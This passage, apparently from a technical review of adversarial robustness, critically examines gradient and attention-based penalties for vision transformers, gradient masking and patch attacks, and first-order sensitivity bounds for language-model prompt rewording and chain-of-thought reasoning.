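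Yudin and colleagues reran SpecFormer on CIFAR-100 with a much stronger baseline, a ViT-B with 90.9% clean accuracy. With penalty coefficients of $10^{-2}$, accuracy rose only from 26.9% to 27.6% under four-step PGD at $2/255$, and from 2.1% to 3.0% under AutoAttack. They also measured the spectral norm of the whole model's Jacobian at every test image, and the penalty hardly changed the mean. SpecFormer lowers the weight norms, but in this replication it didn't noticeably lower the network's sensitivity.

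### Penalising the softmax term

JaSMin, the method of Yudin and colleagues, penalises their bound on the softmax Jacobian instead of the weights. If $p_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th largest weight in an attention row, let

$$g_k = p_{(k)}\big(1-p_{(k)}+p_{(k+1)}\big).$$

The simpler version adds $\lambda\sum\log g_1$ to the loss. The sum runs over layers and heads, and each head contributes either the largest value or the average over its rows. A low $g_1$ rules out rows whose largest weight is intermediate. If $g_1\le 0.1$, for example, that weight must be below about 0.11 or above about 0.89. The other version penalises $\log(g_1/g_k)$, usually with $k=10$. This ratio is 1 when the $k$ largest weights are all equal, so the penalty favours flat rows. In the trained models, JaSMin flattened the attention maps.

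They fine-tuned ViT-B for 40 epochs, using four steps for PGD and ten for AutoAttack. In the table below, the $g_1$ and $g_1/g_{10}$ entries use the average over attention rows and $\lambda=10^{-2}$. The mild version uses $g_1/g_{10}$ with the maximum over attention rows and $\lambda=10^{-3}$.

| CIFAR-100 model | Clean | PGD, $2/255$ | PGD, $4/255$ | AutoAttack, $2/255$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.9% | 26.9% | 12.9% | 2.1% |
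| JaSMin, $g_1$ | 89.0% | 33.3% | 19.0% | 4.2% |
| JaSMin, $g_1/g_{10}$ | 89.1% | 33.5% | 19.6% | 3.7% |
| JaSMin, mild | 90.9% | 30.0% | 15.4% | 2.5% |

This penalty clearly lowered the whole-model Jacobian norm, and so the measured sensitivity. It modestly improved accuracy under PGD, but AutoAttack still changes about 95% of the correct predictions. The 4.2% accuracy under AutoAttack may also be too high, because this test used fewer than the usual 100 iterations per gradient attack.

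The results on CIFAR-10 are less consistent. The averaged $g_1$ penalty slightly lowered accuracy under PGD and AutoAttack. Penalizing the maximum of $g_1$ instead of the average raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 2.1% to 4.4%, but lowered accuracy under FGSM at $2/255$ from 74.7% to 65.6%.

The choice of norm may partly explain the small gains. A flat attention row has a low spectral norm but can have the highest possible infinity-to-1 norm, which is more relevant here because these attacks alter every patch. The gains may also be small because JaSMin does not constrain the value part of the attention Jacobian.

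### Bounding every derivative of an attention layer

Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *ART*, argue that a single Lipschitz constant hides too much detail. They define a sensitivity tensor $A$ with one entry for every pair of an output value and an input value of an attention layer:

$$\left|\frac{\partial Z_{if}}{\partial X_{jg}}\right| \le A_{ifjg}\quad\text{for all } X \text{ in a given set},$$

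where $Z_{if}$ is feature $f$ of the output for token $i$, and $X_{jg}$ is feature $g$ of input token $j$. Interval arithmetic gives the bounds. It starts from ranges for the queries, keys and values and works through the scores and attention weights to each derivative. Training then minimises $(1-\lambda)L+\lambda\sum A$, with the sum taken over all entries and layers.

Bouri and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to classify film reviews (IMDB) and to judge whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI). They attacked 1,000 test texts from each dataset with three programs that replace words or alter spellings. Each attack could change up to 40% of the words.

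| Data | Model | Clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | BERT | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.8% | 5.3% |
| IMDB | ART | 91.9% | 85.3% | 72.9% | 78.3% |
| QNLI | BERT | 90.6% | 5.8% | 3.5% | 10.9% |
| QNLI | ART | 90.7% | 64.5% | 43.4% | 42.3% |

These gains are far larger than those of the other attention penalties, but they are hard to interpret. For 256 tokens of 768 features, the paper's tensor has about 39 billion entries per layer. Computing it only once per batch of 64 reviews would still mean about 180 trillion entries per epoch, yet an epoch reportedly took 4.52 minutes with the penalty and 4.48 minutes without it. The training code must therefore use a quantity that takes far less computation than this tensor, so we don't know exactly what the training lowered.

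The IMDB accuracies are also questionable. Bouri and colleagues tested nine values of the penalty strength $\lambda$. Eight gave clean accuracies above 99.6%, while the ninth gave 91.9%, the accuracy reported in their main results. The penalty is unlikely to cause such a jump between neighbouring values. Some evaluations may have used training reviews, which would also inflate robust accuracy if the attacked reviews were among them. Accuracy under TextFooler stayed between 81.5% and 85.3% for all nine values, so the strength of the penalty made little difference.

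They explain the success against TextFooler by saying that it uses gradients to choose words, but it actually deletes words one at a time and measures how the model's scores change. Small gradients alone wouldn't stop this attack, though scores that barely change after a deletion could. Replacing a word with a synonym can also move its vector so far that a bound on derivatives near the original text may not apply.

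On images, Bouri and colleagues used only FGSM and two-step PGD. A small ViT's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 45.6% to 51.2% under FGSM and from 22.4% to 48.3% under PGD, while its clean accuracy fell from 87.1% to 85.1%. They say the penalty should help most against single-step attacks, but here it helped much more against PGD. The comparison is doubtful because the baseline figures exactly match those in SpecFormer, although SpecFormer's stated budget is $2/255$ and ART's is $8/255$. Either the models were tested with different attacks or one of the stated budgets is wrong.

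They also derive certificates from the tensor, but these are not sound. One proposition uses the largest entry of $A$ as a Lipschitz constant in the max norm. For the function $x_1+x_2$, both derivatives are 1, but raising both inputs by 0.1 raises the output by 0.2, so the constant is 2, not 1. The formula for the certified radius bounds how far the predicted class's logit can fall, but not how far a rival's can rise. With a margin of 2, a fall of 1.5 and a rise of 1.5 would change the prediction.

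### What the penalties lowered and how strong the attacks were

The four methods lower different quantities and were tested against attacks of very different strength. Each robust accuracy below is for the strongest attack used on that model.

| Study | Penalised quantity | Model and data | Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues | Whole-model loss gradient | Swin-B, ImageNet | AutoAttack, $4/255$ | 0% → 51.6% |
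| Hu and colleagues | Attention weight norms | ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, $2/255$ | 9.1% → 10.4% |
| Yudin and colleagues | Softmax term | ViT-B, CIFAR-100 | Ten-step AutoAttack, $2/255$ | 2.1% → 4.2% |
| Bouri and colleagues | Attention derivatives | ViT-S, CIFAR-10 | Two-step PGD, $8/255$ as stated | 22.4% → 48.3% |

Weak attacks can greatly overstate a model's robustness. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin-B on FGSM examples and found that, late in training, it classified 52% of images correctly under FGSM but only 10% under 100-step PGD. ART's accuracy on images could fall similarly under a stronger attack. SpecFormer's PGD gains mostly disappeared when Hu and colleagues ran AutoAttack on the same models.

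A penalty on one part of a network also lets the other parts compensate. In a standard transformer, an output matrix follows the value matrix. Dividing the value matrix by 20,000 and multiplying the output matrix by 20,000 leaves every prediction and adversarial example unchanged. But it divides ART's tensor by 20,000, because every derivative in the tensor is proportional to the value matrix. Bouri and colleagues report a reduction of about this size for one layer of their ViT, where the sum of the tensor's entries fell from 833 to 0.04. Training may have found a different solution, but we can't rule out this rescaling from the fall in the tensor alone.

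SpecFormer has the same weakness. Its penalty covers the value matrix but not the output matrix, and the learned scale of the preceding LayerNorm can compensate for smaller query and key matrices. This could explain why the weight norms fell while the whole-model Jacobian hardly changed. JaSMin depends on the attention rows, so this rescaling can't lower it.

Shrinking one layer and enlarging the next to match doesn't change the whole-model gradient. Training could still lower the loss gradient by scaling up the logits, but this wouldn't remove any adversarial examples, so it can't explain the 51.6% accuracy under AutoAttack. JaSMin could lower the Jacobian norm by shrinking the logits, but this would also shrink the margins, which Yudin and colleagues don't report.

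## Attacks that succeed where gradients are small

When PGD fails, there may be no adversarial example within the budget, or the gradient may not have pointed towards one. The gradient norm can be small in either case. It can be small because the model is confident, because an attention row has nearly all its weight on one token, or because the function is flat at the input and steep a short distance away.

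### Confident predictions

With two classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is the gradient of the logit difference multiplied by the probability of the wrong class. Suppose the gradient of the logit difference has norm 10 at two inputs, and the model gives the wrong class a probability of 0.1 at the first and 0.000001 at the second. The loss gradient then has norm 1 at the first input and 0.00001 at the second, a factor of 100,000. But the logit differences are 2.2 and 13.8, so the first-order estimates of the distance to the decision boundary are 0.22 and 1.38, a factor of about six.

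With more classes, where $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$, $p_i$ its probability and $y$ the correct class, the loss gradient is

$$(p_y-1)\nabla z_y+\sum_{i\ne y}p_i\nabla z_i .$$

When a PGD step uses only the signs of the gradient, the shrinkage affects it only through rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, $p_y$ rounds to exactly 1 once the correct logit leads by about 17, and the first term of the gradient disappears. The step then depends only on the other logits, whose probabilities also round to zero at a lead of about 100.

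In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein attacked a published CIFAR-10 defence with very large logits. Almost every entry of the loss gradient was zero, and 100 steps of PGD achieved little. Dividing the logits by a constant, which changes no prediction, made the same attack far more effective.

An attacker can also avoid the softmax by maximising the highest wrong logit minus the correct one, as Carlini and Wagner do. Croce and Hein divide this difference by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, so that rescaling the logits doesn't change the loss. Across the models they tested with max-norm attacks, average robust accuracy was 54.0% with the cross-entropy loss, 49.5% with the Carlini–Wagner loss and 48.5% with their own.

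Computed gradients can vanish even in models built without a defence. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary classifiers to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. On three convolutional networks, standard attacks failed on some images even with an unlimited budget, because the computed gradients had been rounded to zero. The researchers solved the problem by using a loss on the logits, which they adapted to a task with only two classes. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) analyses such rounding errors mathematically.

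### Saturated attention

A softmax inside the network can saturate in the same way. If a row has only two tokens and one scores 20 below the other, the lower-scoring token's weight is about $2\times10^{-9}$, and so is the derivative of that weight with respect to the token's score. Raising the score by 20 would still bring the weight to one half. The three-token example had the same kind of flat region.

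The value and key parts of the attention Jacobian both contain the factor $p_{im}$, so a token $m$ that receives almost no attention weight gets almost no gradient through either part. If the token receives nearly all the weight, only the value part remains.

*Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) measured the ratio of the gradient through the attention weights to the gradient through the values, using ViT and DeiT vision transformers and 100 ImageNet images. The median ratio was between 0.027 and 0.08 in the first eight layers and between 0.10 and 0.47 in the last layer. A few entries can have large gradients even when the median is low, and an attacker would use those entries. A low ratio also doesn't prove that saturation is what makes the gradient through the weights small.

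"Give Me Your Attention: Dot-Product Attention Considered Harmful for Adversarial Patch Robustness" tests more directly whether small gradients can hide a vulnerability. Its attack may set the pixels of one 16 by 16 patch to any values. It adds a term to the cross-entropy loss that raises the attention scores, before the softmax, between other tokens' queries and the patch's key. The gradient of such a score with respect to the key is the query times a constant, so it doesn't vanish when the softmax saturates. The attack rescales queries and keys to an average length of 1, then combines the scores across heads and layers with a smooth maximum. One variant targets only the classification token's query.

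The table gives accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet images after 250 PGD steps, with the patch in the top left corner. "Attention loss" is the variant for the classification token. The patch covers 0.5% of an ordinary image and 0.17% of a 384-pixel one.

| Model | Clean | Cross-entropy | With attention loss | Cross-entropy, momentum | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T | 73.5% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
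| ViT-B | 85.0% | 13.5% | 2.6% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B, 384 pixels | 86.4% | 31.2% | 13.0% | 13.2% | 1.9% |
| DeiT-T | 69.4% | 19.8% | 11.7% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| DeiT-B | 82.0% | 36.0% | 33.7% | 16.8% | 13.1% |
| DeiT-B, 384 pixels | 82.0% | 58.8% | 57.2% | 41.7% | 40.6% |

Momentum, which averages the gradient over successive steps, helped about as much as the attention loss on the two ViT-B models and more on the DeiT models. The ordinary gradient must therefore have contained much of the information that plain PGD did not use. The attention loss still added 11 points on the larger ViT-B, but only one on the larger DeiT-B. The attention loss also depends heavily on rescaling the queries and keys. Without rescaling, accuracy on ViT-B stayed above 79%.

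A rival loss, Patch-Fool, provides better evidence for saturation. It raises the attention weights after the softmax. With momentum, it left the larger ViT-B with 47.8% accuracy, compared with 1.9% for the loss on pre-softmax scores. Smaller patches reduced accuracy less. With the strongest attack, an 8 by 8 patch left ViT-B at 50.1% and DeiT-B at 65.3%.

The attack also worked on DETR, an object detector that feeds the output of a convolutional network into a transformer. On 100 photographs, the version with a ResNet-101 had a mean average precision of 54.4. A patch covering less than 0.64% of the image lowered it to 31.8 with the cross-entropy loss alone and to 2.1 with the attention loss added.

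These models are old, but their basic vulnerability isn't due to how they were trained. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) trained a DeiT and a ResNet-50 of similar size with the same settings. One adversarial patch changed 61.5% of the DeiT's correct predictions and 30.6% of the ResNet's.

Gu and colleagues report that dividing the attention scores by a temperature makes the transformer harder to attack with patches. This is a problem for gradient norms as a measure of sensitivity, because the same change can make gradients larger. Dividing by 4 reduces a gap of 20 between two scores to 5, which makes the derivative of the attention weight about 800,000 times as large. Yet a patch that starts with the lower score and raises it by 25 before the division would get 78% of the weight instead of 99%.

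### Is rounding to blame in vision transformers?

Jain and Dutta (2024), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, argue that rounding in the attention softmax masks gradients. They found that in the last block of an ordinary ViT-B, the gap between the two highest scores in a single row could reach into the hundreds. The exponential of −104 is already zero in 32-bit arithmetic, so a gap of that size or more rounds every weight in the row except the largest to zero.

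The gaps are real, but the obstacle is probably saturation itself rather than rounding. At a gap of 104, the exact derivative would be around $10^{-45}$, so perfect arithmetic would not help the attacker. At the output, a tiny factor multiplies the whole gradient, and PGD can cancel it by taking signs. Inside an attention block, however, the tiny term is added to much larger gradients through the values and the residual connection, so losing it to rounding changes nothing.

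Their remedy multiplies the scores in each attention block by a factor between $10^{-7}$ and 1. They use gradient steps to find the factors that most change the network's internal features, then run the attack on the rescaled model. For an adversarially trained ViT-B at $8/255$, accuracy under 100-step PGD fell from 61.1% to 58.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 30.0% to 27.0% on CIFAR-100. Plain PGD remained weaker even with 1,000 steps.

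These figures can't establish that the original model was masking its gradients. Jain and Dutta explain in their supplement that the attacker receives the rescaled model, and rescaling attention scores, unlike rescaling the logits, changes the function. The rescaled model may therefore be less robust than the original. The right test would apply the perturbations found on the rescaled model to the original one.

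One result is also hard to believe. Multiplying all scores by 0.0001 reduces even a gap of 100 between two scores to 0.01, which makes attention almost uniform, but clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 87.4% to 86.2%. Either this model's accuracy barely depends on its attention weights or the scaling didn't work as described.

Their training results are more convincing because they attacked each model as trained. A ViT-B with conventional adversarial training had 59.1% accuracy under PGD and 53.1% under AutoAttack. When they adjusted the attention scales every few epochs during training, accuracy was 58.1% under PGD and 56.6% under AutoAttack. The smaller gap suggests that PGD overestimated the second model's robustness by less, and the gain under AutoAttack shows that controlling the scores has some practical value.

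In *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021) had earlier looked for gradient masking in vision transformers and found little sign of it. They used BPDA, an attack that replaces a troublesome step with a differentiable approximation when computing gradients. BPDA should have beaten PGD if masking had been protecting the models, but it did worse on every model. The perturbation budgets were 0.031 on CIFAR-10 and 0.062 on ImageNet, and the table gives accuracy on images the model had classified correctly.

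| Model and data | One step (FGSM) | PGD | BPDA | PGD with automatic steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | 39.5% | 0.0% | 20.3% | 0.0% |
| ViT-L, CIFAR-10 | 56.3% | 1.2% | 28.7% | 0.0% |
| ViT-B, ImageNet | 23.1% | 0.0% | 7.3% | 0.0% |
| ViT-L, ImageNet | 27.9% | 0.0% | 8.4% | 0.0% |

The zeros in the last column matter more than BPDA's failure, which might only mean that the approximation was poor. Any saturation in these models didn't stop a good gradient attack. This doesn't contradict the other two studies. Mahmood and colleagues attacked undefended models and could change every pixel, so the gradient path through the values may have been enough for the attack to succeed. Lovisotto's attacker controlled a single patch, and Jain and Dutta's models were robust enough that a masking effect of a few points was visible.

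### Flat at the input, steep nearby

The large gap in the table between one-step and many-step attacks shows how quickly the gradient at the clean image stops being useful. The gap also occurs in convolutional networks, one of which had 85.2% accuracy under FGSM and 0% under PGD in the same study.

Training can make this worse. In *Guidance Through Surrogate*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-18 on one-step adversarial examples with a large random start and label smoothing, which sets the target probability for the correct class below 1. Increasing only the label smoothing raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 0% to about 75%. They attribute the increase to a loss that is smooth only close to the training data.

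The proof that label smoothing always weakens the training gradient is wrong. When the predicted probability of the correct class is 1, the gradient with respect to its logit is zero without smoothing and positive with it. The experiment still shows that ordinary PGD can make a model with little robustness appear highly robust.

### Checks for masking

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) reports several checks on convolutional networks for CIFAR-10. SPSA estimates gradients from the model's outputs, without backpropagation. "Unlimited" is PGD with no perturbation budget, which should always reduce accuracy to 0% because the attacker could turn every image grey. The attacks with a budget used $8/255$. The last column gives the mean Euclidean norm of the loss gradient at the clean image.

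| Training method | FGSM | PGD | Unlimited | SPSA | AutoAttack | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD examples | 35.0% | 29.5% | 0% | 39.0% | 27.5% | 0.020 |
| FGSM examples, $16/255$ | 77.0% | 0.0% | 0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.742 |
| Jacobian penalty | 18.5% | 13.0% | 0% | 22.0% | 10.0% | 0.025 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 76.0% | 73.5% | 4% | 73.0% | 39.0% | 0.022 |
| Feature Scatter | 71.5% | 67.5% | 0% | 67.0% | 39.0% | 0.021 |

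The gap between one-step and multi-step attacks shows that the model trained on FGSM examples has masked gradients. Its loss rises sharply close to the image and then falls, so a full-sized step overshoots the peak. This model also has the largest gradient norm in the table, so masked gradients are not always small.

Feature Scatter's weakness is much harder to detect. Its accuracy under FGSM and PGD differs by only four points, the unlimited attack succeeds on every image, and SPSA lowers accuracy only half a point further than PGD. Yet AutoAttack removes another 28 points, so running one or two checks is clearly not enough.

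Gradient masking doesn't affect gradient-free attacks, but they can miss many adversarial examples. Lovisotto's larger ViT-B kept 65.9% accuracy under a random search over patches, but only 1.9% under the best gradient attack. Running PGD for more steps also has limits, because with a fixed step size it tends to level off after a few iterations. Croce and Hein halve the step size when progress stalls and restart from the best point so far. Random restarts help when the loss is unusually flat around the image, and a loss on the logits helps when the output is saturated. Naseer and colleagues guide the attack with the gradients of a second model that has no masking.

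The table also shows why ranking models by gradient norm can be misleading. Four of the five models have norms between 0.020 and 0.025, but their accuracy under AutoAttack ranges from 10% to 39%.

### What the maximum over a ball would catch

The gradient norm at a single point can be small even when the model has any of the three kinds of vulnerability. But if the model is differentiable and a ball around that point contains an adversarial example, the true maximum of the gradient norm over the ball will reflect the vulnerability.

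Suppose the probability of error at the input is 0.000001 and there is an adversarial example at distance 0.5. The correct class has a probability of at most one half at that example, so the cross-entropy rises from almost zero at the input to at least $\log 2\approx0.69$. The loss gradient must therefore have a norm of at least $0.69/0.5\approx1.4$ somewhere on the line between the two points, even if its norm is only 0.00001 at the input. Similarly, the gradient norm of the logit difference must somewhere reach the margin divided by the distance. Both bounds hold whether the gradient at the input was small because of a saturated attention row or a flat region.

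A high maximum gradient norm does not always mean the model is vulnerable, since the function may be steep in a direction that makes the correct answer more certain. The larger problem is finding the maximum. Gradient ascent can stall in the same flat regions as PGD, and random sampling has the weakness that Goodfellow found in CLEVER.

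## Gradient-based sensitivity in language models

A language model looks up each input token in a table of learned vectors, called embeddings. Its output can be differentiated with respect to these vectors, but not with respect to the tokens, which are discrete. An attacker who can send only text can replace one embedding with another from the table, but can't change an embedding by a small chosen amount.

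### What a gradient predicts about a word swap

A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 100,000 points in a space of thousands of dimensions, so almost every point near a token's embedding matches no token. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) maps perturbed embeddings back to the nearest token and reports that the nearest token is still the original one, even when the vectors have changed substantially. Attackers also have difficulty converting adversarial embeddings into text. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) reports that an adversarial embedding tends to lose its effect when real tokens replace it.

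The embedding table also fixes the size of every jump between tokens. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) approximates an infinitesimal change by swapping in a nearby token, but that step can't be made any smaller. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) looks for the smallest possible steps in a BERT model that classifies film reviews. The candidates include commas, full stops and numbers, which rarely affect whether a review is positive, so the shortest step is often of little use to an attacker.

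Swapping a token with embedding $e$ for one with embedding $e'$ changes a log probability by about $g\cdot(e'-e)$, where $g$ is the gradient of that log probability with respect to $e$. The size of this first-order estimate is at most $\|g\|\,\|e'-e\|$. With a gradient norm of 2 and an embedding shift of 0.5, the estimated change is at most 1, which multiplies or divides the probability by up to about 2.7. Few swaps come close to this limit, because $e'-e$ rarely points along the gradient. If the same shift were in a random direction in 4,096 dimensions, the typical change would be about 0.016.

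The true change can also exceed the limit. If the gradient changes at a rate of up to 10 per unit of distance, curvature over a distance of 0.5 can add $\tfrac12\times10\times0.5^2=1.25$, which is more than the first-order term. The estimate is also poor when the model is so confident that the gradient is close to zero, since inserting or replacing a word such as "not" could still reverse the answer. If an edit changes the number of tokens, as many typos do, the two inputs have different sizes and $e'-e$ is undefined unless they are aligned.

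Research on language models includes claims about sensitivity to three kinds of change. The first is harmless rewording, such as paraphrases, typos and format changes not chosen to cause errors. The second is worst-case word changes, which an attacker finds by searching. The third is continuous changes to embeddings or hidden states, including changes that no text can produce. A model can answer consistently under ordinary paraphrases and still fail on a rare edit that an attacker finds.

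### Prompts with the same meaning

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, applied the first-order bound to harmless rewording. If two prompts have hidden states $h_0$ and $h_1$ at some layer, the bound on the change in the log probability of the next token $y$ is

$$\|\nabla_h\log p(y\mid h_0)\|\;\|h_1-h_0\|.$$

They computed it layer by layer for 11 models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 families, the largest with four billion parameters. They used 500 examples from each of four multiple-choice datasets (ARC Challenge, CommonsenseQA, MMLU and OpenBookQA) and from Alpaca, a set of open-ended instructions. Twelve templates provided different wordings of the same request.

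Liu and Chu compared the bound with the models' behaviour using PromptSensiScore. For each question, this is the share of template pairs in which one template leads to a correct answer and the other to a wrong one. If six of the 12 templates lead to a correct answer, 36 of the 66 pairs disagree and the question scores 0.55. Within each model family, models with a higher average bound had a higher score. Liu and Chu call the correlation strong but report no coefficient, and each family has only two or three models.

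In Llama3.2-3B on ARC Challenge, the gradient norm fell with depth, but the distance between the prompts' hidden states rose from almost zero to about 70, so the bound rose too. Liu and Chu conclude that language models push prompts with the same meaning apart, whereas an image classifier they trained pulled images of the same class together. But they scaled the image features to length 1, which limited those distances to at most 2, and evidently didn't scale the language models' hidden states. The length of hidden states tends to grow with depth in these models, so the distance between two states can rise even if the angle between them stays the same.

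The bound can also miss differences between prompts, because its formula uses one vector per prompt, apparently the hidden state of the last token. If two prompts end in the same token, their distance at the embedding layer is close to zero, and so is the bound, even though earlier words differ and can change the answer. In the upper layers, the last token's hidden state contains more information about the prompt, but a distance of 70 is large for a linear approximation. Liu and Chu acknowledge that this approximation may introduce errors.

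Liu and Chu's intervention experiment shows how much of the difference between two prompts is missing from the last token's state. They ran one prompt, replaced that state at a chosen layer with the state from the other prompt, and let the model finish. For Qwen1.5-4B on ARC Challenge, the average difference in log probability was 2.49 without the replacement, a factor of 12 in probability. It fell to 1.66 when they replaced the state a quarter of the way through the network, 1.06 at the halfway point and 0.73 at three quarters. It would have fallen to zero if the last token's state contained everything that differed between the prompts. Liu and Chu take the reduction as evidence that distance causes sensitivity, but copying part of one computation into another should bring the outputs closer whether or not the first-order bound is accurate.

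The study gives good evidence that harmless rewording affects these models and some evidence that the bound tracks this effect within a family, but it doesn't test attacks.

Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, also studied harmless changes, including typos, invisible characters and new prompt formats. They found that such changes can shift a model's logits consistently in one direction, and that subtracting a constant from the logits can recover some accuracy. Subtracting a constant changes the margin but not the gradients or Lipschitz constants, so robustness to rewording can improve without a change in either measure.

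If each of $n$ inputs moves by at most $c$ and a logit has Euclidean Lipschitz constant $\gamma$, the logit can't shift by more than $c\gamma\sqrt n$. A smaller $\gamma$ therefore limits the average shift too, so the argument that a large average shift makes it futile to reduce the Lipschitz constant goes too far.

### Chains of reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which is known as chain-of-thought reasoning. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, modelled this as a repeated function $h_k=f(h_{k-1},x)$, where $x$ is the embedded prompt and $h_k$ the hidden state after step $k$. They assume that

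$$\|f(h,x)-f(h',x')\|\le\gamma\|h-h'\|+C\|x-x'\|$$

with $\gamma<1$, so each step shrinks any difference it inherits from the previous one. If the prompt changes by $\delta$, their bound on the change after $K$ steps is

$$\Big(A\gamma^K+\frac{C}{1-\gamma}(1-\gamma^K)\Big)\|\delta\|,$$

where $A$ is the largest possible ratio of the change after the first step to $\|\delta\|$. They conclude that longer reasoning reduces the effect of a perturbation but can't remove it.

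The second half of this conclusion is reasonable as a statement about the bound, which approaches $C\|\delta\|/(1-\gamma)$ rather than zero, but the first half doesn't follow. Both prompts start from the same state, $h_0=0$, so the assumption implies that $A$ is at most $C$. The bound then rises with the number of steps, because each step brings in the changed prompt again, which adds more than the shrinking removes. With $A=C=1$ and $\gamma=0.5$, the bound is 1.5 times the perturbation after one step, 1.75 after two and 1.875 after three, approaching 2.

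The Lipschitz assumption is also doubtful for written reasoning. A model that always picks the most likely token can switch to a different word after a tiny change in its logits, and the rest of the chain then continues from that word. Wang and colleagues estimated $\gamma$ by treating the bound as an equality and fitting it to data. All 12 estimates were below 1. However, the theory treats $\gamma$ as a fixed property of the model, while the estimates for Qwen3-8B ranged from 0.015 to 0.754 across datasets.

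The experiments used between 11 and 29 prompts for each combination of four models and three datasets of hard questions (MATH, MMLU-Pro and GPQA). The models were Llama2-7B, Llama3.1-8B, a version of Llama3.1-8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and Qwen3-8B. An entropy score measured how much the answers varied between prompts, from 0 when all answers agree to 1 when all differ.

This variation had a correlation of 0.619 with the spread of the prompts' embeddings. It also rose with the length of the input embedding (0.506) and, more weakly, of the final hidden state (0.229). The last two results agree in direction with the paper's bound for a simplified attention layer without a softmax. However, these correlations pool questions from all four models, so they could partly reflect differences between the models in ability and embedding scale.

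Wang and colleagues asked for between one and 16 reasoning steps, and the variation fell and then levelled off as the number of steps increased. This result suggests that longer reasoning may well make answers steadier under rewording, but their theorem doesn't explain why. They didn't search for the worst wording or the worst embedding.

### Stability at the last hidden state

The Token Constraint Bound, which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, introduced, ignores everything before the final hidden state $h$. Each token $i$ has a probability $p_i$ and an output vector $w_i$, whose dot product with $h$ is the token's logit. The bound is a tolerance $\epsilon$ divided by the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian $J$ of the probabilities with respect to $h$:

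$$\delta_{\text{TCB}}=\frac{\epsilon}{\|J\|_F},\qquad \|J\|_F^2=\sum_i p_i^2\,\|w_i-\mu\|^2,$$

where $\mu=\sum_i p_iw_i$ is the average output vector. To first order, a change in $h$ shorter than $\delta_{\text{TCB}}$ moves the probability vector by less than $\epsilon$.

Liu and colleagues describe this as the largest change the hidden state can withstand before the model's preferred token changes significantly. That description is wrong. They set $\epsilon=1$, but two probability vectors can never be more than $\sqrt2$ apart, so a tolerance of 1 allows almost any change. The logits are linear in $h$, so one can calculate the distance at which the top token changes exactly, as the margin divided by the distance between the two output vectors. For two tokens whose output vectors are 2 apart, the results are:

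| Probabilities | Token Constraint Bound | Exact distance to a new top token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 36 | 2.3 |

The bound can be even more misleading when the model is very unsure. If 10,000 tokens are equally likely and each output vector is at distance 1 from the average, the bound is 100, even though an arbitrarily small change can alter the top token. The same effect gives a uniform attention row a small spectral norm.

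Measurements on Llama-3.1-8B show this problem. Across 309 varied prompts, the bound correlated at 0.95 with the flatness of the probabilities and at −0.40 with the logit margin. It rose with the margin only among 360 prompts with confident predictions, where the correlation was 0.62.

Liu and colleagues also rewrote prompts to raise both accuracy and the bound. On ambiguous MMLU questions, the performance drop under small prompt changes fell from 30% to 10%. Selecting for accuracy could have produced some of that gain, so a comparison with prompts chosen for low perplexity is more informative. Average accuracy was similar, at 72% and 70%, but accuracy under the worst tested change was 65% with the bound and 40% with perplexity. This is some evidence that the bound helps choose prompts that are less sensitive to harmless rewording.

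But the bound ranks groups of questions in the wrong order. With the original prompts, it averaged 1,983 on the ambiguous MMLU questions and 772 on the confident ones, although performance dropped by 30% and 10% respectively. The bound doesn't indicate correctness either. In one maths problem, adding the clarification "(7 days)" reduced accuracy from 100% to zero while the bound rose from 8.2 to 47.

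### Rounding at very small scales

The Jacobian describes a smooth function, but computers store numbers with limited precision. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They moved an embedding a small distance in a chosen direction and divided the change in the final hidden state by that distance.

For the prompt "The capital of France is" in Llama, the largest singular value of the Jacobian was 615. For a very small step, the ratio of output change to input change should not exceed this value, but the measured ratio was over 900. When Islam and colleagues added tiny random noise to the inputs and averaged the outputs, the ratio fell to about 600 with ten samples and stayed there with more. The excess therefore came from rounding.

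In 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers near 0.01 are about $9\times10^{-10}$ apart. A change of less than half that gap is rounded away, and a slightly larger one moves the stored number by the whole gap. Further rounding in each layer can also change the output. If rounding alone moves the output by $10^{-4}$, dividing by the input step gives an apparent gain of one million for a step of $10^{-10}$, but 0.001 for a step of 0.1.

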